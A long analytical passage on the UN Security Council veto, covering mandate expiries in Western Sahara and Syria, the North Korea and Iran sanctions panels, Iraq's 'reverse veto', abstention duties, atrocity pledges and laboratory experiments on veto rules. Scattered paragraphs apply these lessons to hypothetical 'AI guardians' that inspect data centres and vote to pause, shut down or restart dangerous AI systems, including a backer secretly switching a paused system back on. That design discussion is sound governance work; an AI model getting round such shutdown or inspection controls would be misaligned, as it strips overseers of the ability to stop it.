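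The Council then voted on Russia's draft, a one-year renewal on the existing terms. It failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Le360's *Trois voix sur quinze* lists the three supporters as China, Russia and Somalia. The draft was six votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if the United States had abstained. Some outlets wrongly reported that the United States vetoed it, including Radio France Internationale in allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara* (2026), as did the campaign group Western Sahara Resource Watch in *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions*.

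This affects who shares responsibility for the mission's end. If six of the eleven abstainers had supported a plain renewal, the United States would have had to let it pass or end the mission with a veto. Some abstainers may have expected that veto and seen no point in provoking it. Others may have thought the old mandate, which promised a referendum that nobody was organising, was no longer worth renewing.

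Russia's vote implies that it preferred no mission to one on American terms. The United States seems to have preferred no mission to one on the old terms, although its vote is weaker evidence because the Russian draft was going to fail anyway. Expiry was probably both governments' second choice, and it happened because neither could get its first. If the mission had continued by default, Russia would have had its first choice without anyone's agreement. The end date let the United States press for changes, but the threat of losing the mission worked only on members that minded losing it.

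The parties to the conflict were similarly divided. Morocco welcomed the mission's end and said that the Council should now drop the subject. The Polisario Front regretted the loss of the mission but was satisfied that the American draft had failed. Before the vote, it had warned that adoption would force it to abandon the peace process.

The mandate ran out at midnight on 31 October, and the UN began to send home about 160 military observers and close about 13 sites, according to the Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase* (2026). Even if the Council later reached an agreement, the UN would have to find new observers and persuade Morocco to admit them.

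Vetoes had ended missions before. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, a month after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. China said the force had done its job. In June 2009 Russia vetoed the renewal of an observer mission in Georgia, which it had fought in a war the previous summer. European Union monitors remained in Georgia but could not enter Abkhazia, the breakaway region where the UN had worked.

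Even small risks of a veto accumulate over repeated renewals. Suppose each permanent member has a 1 per cent chance of vetoing any renewal of a mission, independently of the others. The mission then has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving one renewal (0.99⁵), a 61 per cent chance of surviving ten (0.99⁵⁰), and a 17 per cent chance of surviving 35 (0.99¹⁷⁵). Real vetoes are not random, but a mission that needs five governments' consent every year can last for decades only if none of them falls out with the others over it.

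### Aid across Syria's borders

A member can also use the threat of expiry to shrink a programme before ending it. In July 2014 the Council unanimously allowed the UN to bring aid into opposition-held parts of Syria without the government's consent, through four crossings from Iraq, Jordan and Turkey. According to Good Authority, a political science website, China and Russia had never before voted to override the Syrian government because of human suffering. They regarded the arrangement as temporary, and the Council had to renew it regularly.

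In January 2020, with the authorisation about to expire, the sponsors dropped the crossing from Iraq on the day of the vote to get their text adopted, according to Security Council Report's *February 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The adopted text also left out the crossing from Jordan and set a new term of six months instead of twelve. Forty UN convoys had used the Iraqi crossing the year before, according to the International Rescue Committee (2020). According to the United Nations (2020), a senior UN official told the Council soon after the vote that hundreds of thousands of medical items were stuck on trucks in Iraq. That July the Council cut the remaining two crossings to one, Bab al-Hawa, on the Turkish border.

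Russia's vetoes had by then become part of the bargaining, as Security Council Report's *The Demise of the Syria Cross-border Aid Mechanism* (2023) describes. A veto would lead to new drafts and eventually to a smaller programme that Russia could accept. The other members had a strong reason to concede, because they preferred a smaller programme to none.

In July 2023 the bargaining failed. Brazil and Switzerland had wanted to keep Bab al-Hawa open for twelve months and offered nine as a compromise. Russia wanted six, vetoed their draft, and said it would not accept even a brief extension for more talks, according to PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*. Thirteen members had supported the nine-month text. Russia's own draft won only two votes, too few to pass, so the votes against it by Britain, France and the United States did not count as vetoes.

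The choice between six and nine months decided whether the authorisation would run out in the middle of winter. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions* records France's argument that aid agencies needed the predictability of a longer renewal. Russia accused the sponsors of staging a vote to provoke its veto. Both sides had reason to expect the other to give in, since that had happened so often.

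Two days later the Syrian government gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months. Its conditions included a ban on communicating with groups it called terrorist, and the UN's humanitarian office objected that it had to talk to whoever controlled the area. Deliveries through the crossing resumed that September, after further negotiations. The interruption was serious because 79 of the 99 trucks that entered from Turkey on the authorisation's last day had used Bab al-Hawa, according to Security Council Report (2023). Aid could still cross without the mandate, but the government whose consent the Council had overridden now had the power to stop it.

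The mandate may also have made the aid more vulnerable. In 2014 a group of international lawyers argued in an open letter that UN agencies did not need Council authorisation to help civilians across a border if a government was arbitrarily refusing consent. UN officials were more cautious. They waited for a resolution and then treated its expiry as the end of their permission. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that the Council "should not be entrusted with decisions about humanitarian assistance", according to DW's *Russia vetoes Syria humanitarian aid*. The complaint is reasonable, but the 2014 resolution gave aid workers legal cover they would otherwise have lacked.

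### North Korea: the sanctions stay and the monitors go

The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date. It imposed the first in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and Russia voted for every round up to the last in 2017. The United States would almost certainly veto any attempt to lift them. But the panel of experts that the Council set up in 2009 to investigate violations needed renewal every year.

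On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for renewal, and China abstained. Russia had also asked the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves, which would have let it end them with a veto too. The veto also ended the panel's investigation of reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

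That October, eleven governments, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, announced a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean shipments of artillery ammunition and missiles to Russia. No veto can close the team, because it does not depend on the Council, but it also has no UN mandate, and its members are the United States and its allies and partners. The old panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, who could dilute its reports but also made them harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

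Rival backers could face the same problem if they let one another's AI guardians inspect their largest data centres under an agreement that needed yearly renewal. A backer could tolerate inspections until a guardian found something embarrassing, then refuse to renew. The others could still track chip sales or electricity use from outside, but they would see less and find it harder to convince anyone who did not already trust them.

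### Iraq and the reverse veto

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with no end date. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out early the next year. In April 1991 the Council promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. That agreement required a Council vote, which any permanent member could veto.

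American officials soon indicated that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, said in May 1991 that they would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. France and Russia increasingly wanted to ease the sanctions, but nobody forced a vote on ending them, because the United States would obviously have vetoed it. The United States therefore kept the sanctions in place for years without casting a veto. The Council lifted them in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had overthrown Saddam.

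David Caron (1993), an American professor of international law, called this power a "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. A reverse veto stops the Council from ending or changing a measure it has already adopted, whereas an ordinary veto stops it from adopting one. Caron worried that this could undermine the Council's legitimacy, because a single permanent member can hold all the members to a measure after the circumstances in which they approved it have changed.

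A reverse veto also weakens the measure it keeps in place. Sanctions are supposed to give a government a reason to comply, but Saddam had less reason once American officials had said that compliance would not end the sanctions. Governments that foresee a reverse veto may also refuse to authorise a measure at all.

Caron suggested that the Council write a different voting rule for ending a measure into the resolution that creates it, so that one permanent member could not prolong the measure when nearly everyone else wants it to end. The Council would have to agree to this rule at the start, when the permanent members still need one another's votes and don't yet know which of them will want the measure to continue.

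### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the reverse veto deliberately. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed that. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, solved the problem by changing the default.

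1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. This starts a thirty-day clock.
2. The Council must vote within the thirty days on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the draft passes under the usual voting rule, the sanctions stay lifted.
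4. If no such draft passes, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again when the thirty days are over.

Russia and China could vote to continue sanctions relief, but Britain, France or the United States could veto the draft. The clause would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old resolutions were back in force by then.

Governments first disputed the clause in 2020. The United States had left the deal in 2018 but said it could still use the snapback because resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government acted as if they were. The snapback was therefore automatic only if other governments accepted that it had been validly triggered.

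France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a better claim, since they had stayed in the deal and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the clause expired. They acted while talks with Iran were still possible because, once the clause expired in October, they would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

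On 19 September the draft to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It failed without a veto. So did a Russian and Chinese draft a week later, which would have delayed the deadline by six months. The sanctions returned on 27 September. As Lederer reported, they freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. The snapback let Britain and France restore sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections without casting a veto.

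Russia, China and Iran rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. In their view, the notification was therefore void and resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October. No court has ruled on the question, but the European reading fits the text better, because the resolution requires only that the notifying participant believe there has been a serious breach. China is right that the United States abandoned the deal first, but that does not show that the other participants lost their right to use the clause.

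### A rule in force on paper

The snapback restored the old sanctions and the arrangements for monitoring them, including a panel of experts with a one-year mandate. Keeping the panel therefore required a new resolution, which Russia and China vetoed on 17 September 2026, nine days before the mandate ran out. Eleven members supported the renewal, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

Russia told the Council that the subject was no longer on its agenda, and France replied that the snapback had legally restored the sanctions and the duty to monitor them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that when the General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later, China blamed the impasse on the US withdrawal from the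 deal and on US strikes against Iran during negotiations. The European Union's delegate said that no state should prevent the Council from functioning.

The American delegation said it would stop trying to establish the panel and concentrate on finding a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of targets. This implies that the committee still had no chair almost a year after the sanctions returned. The Council's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct both tasks as well.

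Most of the Council therefore considers the sanctions on Iran to be in force, but Russia and China consider them void. The UN has no customs officers or bank inspectors, so each government has to enforce sanctions at its own ports and banks. The arms embargo depends heavily on Russia and China, which are among the countries most likely to sell Iran weapons. North Korea is an even clearer case, because Russia broke an arms embargo that it had voted for.

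The default still has some value. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback, and governments that seize a shipment of missile parts can cite a Council resolution. The snapback gave willing governments a legal basis to act, but it could not make others cooperate. An agreement to keep a dangerous AI system offline until all the guardians consented to its restart would be similarly weak if the system ran in the data centre of a backer that rejected the agreement. The backer could switch it on again, and the others would need a way to detect this and respond.

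### Measures that outlast their purpose

Making every protective measure permanent would prevent a veto from ending it, but Iraq shows the harm this can do. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The trade ban lasted another twelve years. From the end of 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the sanctions committee decided by consensus, and in 2002 American and British objections were holding up about $5 billion worth of goods.

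The sanctions' harm to civilians is hard to measure. UNICEF estimated in 1999 that half a million more young children had died than would have if earlier progress against child mortality had continued. *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) showed that later surveys found no such surge in deaths, and concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the data. The sanctions still impoverished many people who had no say in Iraq's weapons policy. Defenders of the sanctions can point out that, according to the same American investigators, Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once they ended. That is a better argument for continued inspections and an arms embargo than for a ban on most trade.

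The experience made other members wary of open-ended sanctions. In May 2000, when the Council imposed an arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia, which were at war, it limited the embargo to twelve months. The embargo lapsed the following year, after the two countries had made peace. Such time limits later became common. They remove the reverse veto, but they also let one permanent member end sanctions that everyone else still wants.

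Missions without an end date have a similar problem, because a veto can stop the Council from closing them. The Council set up the UN administration in Kosovo in 1999 for an initial twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and took over most of the work of government, but the mission stayed. Russia, which does not recognise Kosovo, could veto any resolution to close the mission. The wording has protected the mission from being ended by a veto, but has also kept it going after most of its original job disappeared.

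If guardians jointly paused an AI system with no end date, one of them could keep a competitor's model offline by vetoing the end of the pause long after engineers had fixed the fault. If the pause lapsed after thirty days, the suspect system's backer could wait and then veto an extension. Caron's idea of a separate rule for termination would work better than either. With five guardians, for example, the pause could continue until any four agreed to lift it, so that no single backer could end or prolong it.

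## Attempts to restrain the use of the veto

Caron's rule would apply only to measures that include it. Other proposals would restrain the veto more generally. Since the permanent members can block any amendment to the Charter, most of these proposals rely on existing powers and duties. Their supporters want permanent members to abstain from votes on their own disputes, promise not to obstruct action against mass atrocities, and answer to the General Assembly for each veto.

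### The duty to abstain

The Charter already contains one restraint on the veto, introduced by the Yalta formula. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI or, if it is local, through a regional organisation. A permanent member that obeyed this rule could not veto a proposal for settling its own dispute. The rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII.

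Council members followed the abstention rule at first. Security Council Report cites eight abstentions between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. It also cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano, who identified sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. These figures suggest that compliance declined, but they don't measure the decline because neither includes the number of votes the rule covered. Five of the eight early abstentions came from elected members, which gave up one vote out of eleven, while a permanent member that abstains gives up the power to stop the decision.

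Hardly any Council member has abstained on these grounds since 1960. In June of that year, Argentina cited the rule when it did not vote on a resolution about the removal of Adolf Eichmann, a fugitive Nazi, from its territory to Israel. In 1980 Britain took no part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was then administering, but did not say that the Charter required this.

In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that denied the validity of the referendum planned in Crimea, the Ukrainian region it was annexing. No Council member mentioned the obligatory abstention rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, and that the other four permanent members may have feared a challenge to their own votes. The second explanation is an inference, but the history supports it. Britain and France had vetoed drafts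 on Suez in 1956, and the United States had vetoed drafts on its invasions of Grenada and Panama.

Governments have raised the abstention rule in Article 27(3) more often since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Norway told the Council in February 2022 that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". In the 2024 Pact for the Future, a statement of shared commitments, the UN's members called for full adherence to the rule. According to a United Nations summary of a March 2025 debate, Liechtenstein argued that the Council's newly adopted American text on Ukraine implied that Russia was a party to a dispute. In November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council called for adherence to the rule, but no Council member joined them.

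The legal scholar Akira Kato concludes that the duty to abstain still binds Council members, and this seems the better view. A permanent member could argue that decades of disuse have ended the duty, just as practice changed the meaning of "concurring votes" in the same paragraph of the Charter. But UN members generally accepted that change, whereas many still object to breaches of the abstention rule.

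It is harder to say when the duty applies. The Charter distinguishes a "dispute" from the broader term "situation" and does not define a party to either. Sponsors often avoid saying whether a draft falls under Chapter VI or Chapter VII, because the ambiguity helps them win votes.

In November 2024, Russia vetoed a draft resolution calling for an end to the fighting in Sudan's civil war, which the other fourteen Council members supported. In *The Judge Who Armed the War*, Bhattacharjee (2026) argues that Russia had a duty to abstain because it was a party to the dispute and the draft fell under Chapter VI of the UN Charter. Bhattacharjee places the draft under Chapter VI because it urged and recommended but did not invoke enforcement powers, and counts Russia as a party because of its material stake in the war. Russia had objected that the draft bypassed Sudan's government. Bhattacharjee takes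 this as an admission that the draft was not an enforcement measure, since enforcement does not need a government's consent.

That inference is weak. Russia and China also complained of interference in internal affairs when they vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe in 2008, and sanctions are clearly enforcement. The argument about the draft's wording is better, but whether Russia was a party is open to dispute, because the main combatants were Sudan's army and a paramilitary force. If arming one side makes a state a party, the United States was a party to the war in Gaza. A definition that broad would apply to many more vetoes, and the permanent members would be even less likely to accept it.

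Russia was clearly a party to the war in Ukraine, but even there it is uncertain whether the duty to abstain applied. The draft of February 2022 said that the Council "decides" that Russia "shall" stop using force, the language of a binding order. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII, but Russia could still have called the draft an enforcement measure. Larry Johnson, the former UN legal official, proposes that sponsors cite Chapter VI explicitly. That would make the duty to abstain clearer, but the resolution would usually be only a recommendation, which the sponsors could get from the General Assembly anyway. Sanctions, referrals to the International Criminal Court and the use of force would remain subject to the veto.

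In March 2026 Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution defining "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). Gaston's *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (2026) records that they had not put it to a vote by the end of the Assembly's session in September. An agreed definition would make it more embarrassing for a permanent member to evade the duty to abstain. It would not settle who decides whether a permanent member is a party if the member denies it, and if the Council had to vote on that question, the member might claim a veto over it too.

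Designers of AI guardians could define conflicts of interest in advance. A guardian might have to stand aside whenever its backer built, funds or hosts the suspect AI system, and an outside body would decide whether this rule applies. Suppose again that each of five guardians approves a justified intervention 95 per cent of the time, but that one never approves action against its own backer. If all five must consent, no intervention against that backer happens. If the conflicted guardian stands aside, the other four all approve about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). But the backer then has no protection if its rivals agree to shut down a harmless system, and a similar fear led the great powers to keep their vetoes over enforcement in 1945.

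### Promises about mass atrocities

In 2000, after the failures in Rwanda and the dispute over Kosovo, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. In its 2001 report, the commission introduced the idea of a "responsibility to protect" populations from mass killing when their own governments fail to do so. It asked the permanent members not to veto military intervention for this purpose if a majority supported it and their "vital state interests" were not involved. This exception was large, because a government can regard an ally's survival as a vital interest, so the proposal would have applied mainly where a permanent member had little reason to use its veto.

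World leaders accepted a responsibility to protect in 2005, but their declaration did not mention restraint in using the veto, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected. In 2012 five small states proposed an Assembly resolution asking permanent members to explain their vetoes and not to block action against atrocities. The UN's chief lawyer advised that the resolution would need a two-thirds majority. The permanent members opposed it, and the sponsors withdrew it.

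Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. The French and Mexican declaration proposes that the five permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. French officials had been working on the idea since 1999. The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency Group, an alliance of mostly small and medium-sized states, wrote a code of conduct that any UN member can join. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution for timely and decisive action to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

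The table shows which permanent members supported each pledge and which co-sponsored resolution 76/262, the 2022 decision to hold a General Assembly debate after a veto.

| | French and Mexican declaration | Code of conduct | Co-sponsored resolution 76/262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |
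| All UN members | 107 | 130 | 83 |

The Holy See and Palestine, both UN observers, have also joined the code. But China, Russia and the United States, the only members to have used the veto since 1990, have signed neither pledge. Britain and France had already gone more than 25 years without a veto when the pledges appeared, so their record since then is weak evidence of whether the pledges work.

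A UN official told Security Council Report that Britain had made the word "credible" a condition of its support for the code. Britain may have worried that a government would present a political attack as a humanitarian measure. The worry is reasonable, but each signatory judges credibility for itself. If the United States had signed the code, it could still have vetoed the Gaza ceasefire drafts as not credible because they did not condemn Hamas.

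Signatories also judge for themselves whether atrocities are taking place. The code calls for the Secretary-General to alert the Council to such situations, but an alert does not oblige anyone to vote a particular way. France has considered having the Secretary-General refer cases to the Council, independently or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states from different regions. This would take the initial judgement away from the governments casting the votes. The Secretary-General would still be under pressure, because any permanent member can veto a second term.

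The code also allows a signatory to abstain. Elected members could therefore keep their promise and still leave a draft short of nine votes.

Malaysia wants a binding rule instead. *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (United Nations, 2025) describes its proposal that a veto should need at least two permanent members, the support of three elected members and the endorsement of a majority in the Assembly. Most blocked proposals met only one veto, but requiring two would not necessarily have saved them, because China could have joined many of Russia's vetoes if Russia had needed a partner. The proposal would also require a Charter amendment.

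### Are some vetoes already unlawful?

The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan argues that permanent members have no right to veto action against atrocities. According to Security Council Report's summary, her 2022 book relies on three bodies of law. The Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. Fundamental rules known as *jus cogens*, which prohibit crimes such as genocide, override any treaty, including the Charter. States also have separate treaty obligations, including a duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. On this view, the veto is a Charter power that members cannot use in ways that break these obligations.

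Sceptics reply that no rule requires the Council to stop atrocities. One of them, Ian Johnstone, notes that the governments at the 2005 summit drafted their text carefully to avoid creating such a duty. The argument from fundamental rules also has a gap, since a prohibition on committing genocide does not obviously require a state to vote for a particular response to it.

Trahan's case is stronger under the Genocide Convention. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence events, and a permanent member usually has a great deal of influence. But the member could answer that the draft resolution it vetoed would not have worked, or that it was trying to stop the killing by other means. Trahan's argument is most convincing when a government blocks an investigation or prosecution and offers nothing in its place.

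Trahan suggests that the Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, though she thinks it may be better to build support first through a resolution and further legal research. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called for an opinion in September 2025. Asking is risky because an unfavourable answer would give the permanent members a judicial endorsement they now lack. A favourable answer would not by itself revive a defeated draft, because the Council would still have to agree to disregard the negative vote. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping after the 1962 opinion, which shows how little such advice can achieve against a determined permanent member.

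### A debate after every veto

Resolution 76/262 is less ambitious, but governments have carried it out. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 April 2022, according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly mandates meeting in wake of any Security Council veto* (2022). The Assembly's president must convene a debate on the situation concerned within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with it. The resolution invites the Council to send a report beforehand and offers the vetoing member an early place on the list of speakers, but does not require that member to speak.

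The United States, Britain and France gave up little by supporting the resolution. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, so the resolution was partly a way to criticise Russia. Britain and France rarely needed the veto, and the General Assembly already debated American vetoes on Israel in its emergency session on Palestine.

By November 2026 the Assembly had held sixteen debates under the resolution. Security Council Report lists thirteen up to the end of 2025, and debates on the Strait of Hormuz, the Iran sanctions panel and Western Sahara followed in 2026. Moutawakil (2026), in *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe*, also counts fifteen before the Western Sahara debate. Gaston lists another six occasions on which an emergency special session discussed the veto instead. Some totals are higher, and in April 2026 the Assembly's president called the Hormuz debate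 the 21st meeting (United Nations, 2026). A single debate can also take several days. The Western Sahara debate began on 10 November, continued the next day and was due to resume on the 23rd, according to Observer (2026) in *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el debate*.

Through the end of 2025, every permanent member that cast a veto spoke at the resulting debate. China also defended its Iran veto in October 2026, according to Global Issues. Governments outside the Council can now expect to hear a justification and answer it, which is a real change. But giving reasons takes little effort, and it would take even less for an AI guardian that can produce a plausible argument for any refusal. Other guardians would need access to the evidence behind the refusal to check whether the stated reason was sound.

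The General Assembly's debates on vetoes have rarely led to further action. Gaston found that neither of the two held in the 2025–26 session produced a resolution, although the Assembly's president had invited members to propose some after the Hormuz veto. Gaston suggests that the Assembly was partly responsible for the "missed opportunity" many speakers complained of. Denmark credited the collective voice of the Council's elected members with helping to restore the Syria aid mandate after Russia's veto in July 2022, but the Council renewed the mandate on 12 July, nine days before the Assembly's debate.

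Vetoes have not become less common. The list by Sievers and Daws, together with the vetoes of 2026, shows that permanent members blocked 14 proposals in the 54 months from November 2017 to April 2022 and 23 in the next 54 months. Israel and the Palestinians were the subject of two proposals in the first period and ten in the second, so the war in Gaza accounts for most of the increase. The number on all other subjects rose from 12 to 13.

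This comparison cannot show the resolution's effect, because relations among the permanent members worsened after the invasion of Ukraine, which also helped the resolution pass. Without the resolution, there might have been even more vetoes. The resolution may also change which disagreements reach a vote. Sponsors have more reason to force a veto when an Assembly debate will follow, which would raise the count, but permanent members have more reason to rely on hidden vetoes, which would lower it. Better evidence would come from negotiations in which a government abandoned a planned veto to avoid the debate.

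### Russia's defence of the veto

Russia denies that the veto needs restraining. In April 2024 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called the veto the "cornerstone" of the UN, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use*. Without it, he said, temporary majorities would push through decisions that nobody could carry out. Russia also argues that the veto makes Council members compromise. Polyanskiy cited the American draft on Gaza that Russia and China vetoed on 22 March 2024. Three days later the Council adopted a clearer demand for a ceasefire, with fourteen votes in favour, compared with eleven for the American draft.

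The point about carrying out decisions has some merit, since sanctions on a country are much weaker if a major power keeps trading with it. The Gaza example is less persuasive because, without any vetoes, the Council would have demanded a ceasefire in December 2023, more than three months earlier than it did. A veto can also end negotiations without producing a compromise, as it did in Western Sahara.

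Russia complains that its opponents propose drafts to embarrass it. The complaint is fair in some cases, and resolution 76/262 gives opponents another reason to propose such drafts. But the complaint is a poor explanation for a veto that ends an existing aid operation or monitoring panel, because the sponsors of a renewal usually want the work to continue.

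## Experiments on veto rules with people and AI agents

Researchers cannot tell from the Council's record whether the veto makes governments compromise, as Russia claims. In a laboratory, they can give only some committees a veto and pay members according to what the committee decides.

### Bargaining over money

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied groups of three people dividing a sum of money. One member proposed a division, which any two votes could pass in ordinary committees, while in the others one of the two had to come from a member with a veto. If a proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes an urgent version, where the sum shrank by half after each failure, and a less urgent one, where it shrank by 5 per cent.

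Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and so lost more money. In the less urgent version, inexperienced groups with a veto player finished 54 per cent of games in the first round and took 1.95 rounds on average, so a typical group lost only about 5 per cent of the money. In theory, a perfectly calculating veto player would take 92 per cent of the money when proposing and 80 per cent when someone else proposed. Actual veto players averaged only 62 and 52 per cent respectively, even in deals that gave the third member nothing.

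Russia is therefore partly right. Members without a veto were more willing to compromise than members of ordinary committees, but veto players were less willing, so most of the compromise came from those without a veto. Veto players gained most when they could also make the proposal, and Sung suggests limiting their right to propose, for example by keeping them from chairing committees. Similarly, an AI guardian that can block a shutdown should not also write the only shutdown plan the others vote on.

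The experiment probably understates how much a permanent member will obstruct, because each failed vote cost the veto player money too. A government shielding an ally may prefer no resolution to any that the other members would accept.

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity, which gives every member a veto. They had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, and the sum shrank by 10 per cent each time a proposal failed. In the first round 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity.

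Some of that gap arises because unanimity needs one more person to agree. But individuals also refused similar offers more often. When a proposal gave them about 30 per cent, roughly what they could expect from waiting, 64 per cent refused it under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Refusing is safer under unanimity because nobody can be excluded from the next deal, as they can be under majority rule.

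That safety was also the main benefit of unanimity. In the last ten of the experiment's fifteen periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing, while nearly every proposal under unanimity gave all three members at least 30 per cent. In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that larger groups were slower under both rules. Unanimity added delay in both small and large groups, but not noticeably more in the large ones.

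Delay can also be worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) gives a theoretical argument for unanimity in a game where the sum to be divided may grow if the group waits. Suppose three people can divide £15 today or £21 tomorrow, and each expects a third of tomorrow's money, or £7. Under majority rule, two of them can take £7.50 each today and leave the third with nothing. Under unanimity, all three would need at least £7 to agree today, and £15 is not enough, so they wait for the larger sum. An AI guardian's veto might similarly stop a hasty shutdown while engineers find a safer one, provided the threat is not growing in the meantime.

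In most of these games the group makes only one decision. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* instead models a committee that meets repeatedly, with each decision standing until a new one replaces it. The veto player can block any loss and wait for a chance to gain more, so that player eventually gets almost everything. This takes longer if the other members are patient or the veto player seldom controls the agenda, but it still happens. The aid programme in Syria shrank in a similar way, although Russia's leverage there came from an expiry date.

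### Why a veto can help members who share a goal

In the bargaining games, one player's gain was usually another's loss. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, removed that conflict. A computer secretly picked a red or a blue jar, each equally likely, and showed each of the nine group members one ball drawn from it. The members then voted on the jar's colour without talking. Everyone earned 100 tokens if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong, worth €2.50 and €0.25 in the rounds that counted for payment.

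The researchers tested several voting rules in 48 sessions, each with 18 students and 50 rounds. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine members voted blue. Under majority rule with a veto, members could vote blue, vote red or veto blue, and the group chose blue if most voted blue and nobody vetoed. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Voting rule | Red and blue balls equally informative | Red balls much more informative |
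|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

In the version with equally informative balls, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. If everyone had voted for the colour of their ball, a group using unanimity would have recognised a blue jar only when all nine balls were blue, which happens about 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹). Many players seem to have understood this, because just over half of those with a red ball voted blue anyway. But the other 47 per cent blocked blue, which was enough for groups to reject most blue jars.

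Majority rule with a veto avoided this problem because a doubtful member could vote red without deciding the matter for everyone. Only about 2 per cent of players with a red ball used the veto.

In the other version, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red and 70 blue. A red ball was therefore 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. Eight blue balls were only about 16 times as likely to come from the blue jar, since (0.99/0.70)⁸ is roughly 16, so one person with a red ball had better evidence than eight colleagues with blue ones. Under majority rule the eight could outvote that person, but with a veto the group could follow the stronger evidence. In this version, the small gap between unanimity and majority rule with a veto was not statistically significant.

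In a later theoretical paper, *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue that majority rules with a veto are in general better than the usual forms of unanimity. The Security Council has a similar rule, since its permanent members can abstain without vetoing. AI guardians would need a similar option. If they can answer only yes or no and every no is a veto, a guardian with a mild doubt has to either suppress it or stop the intervention.

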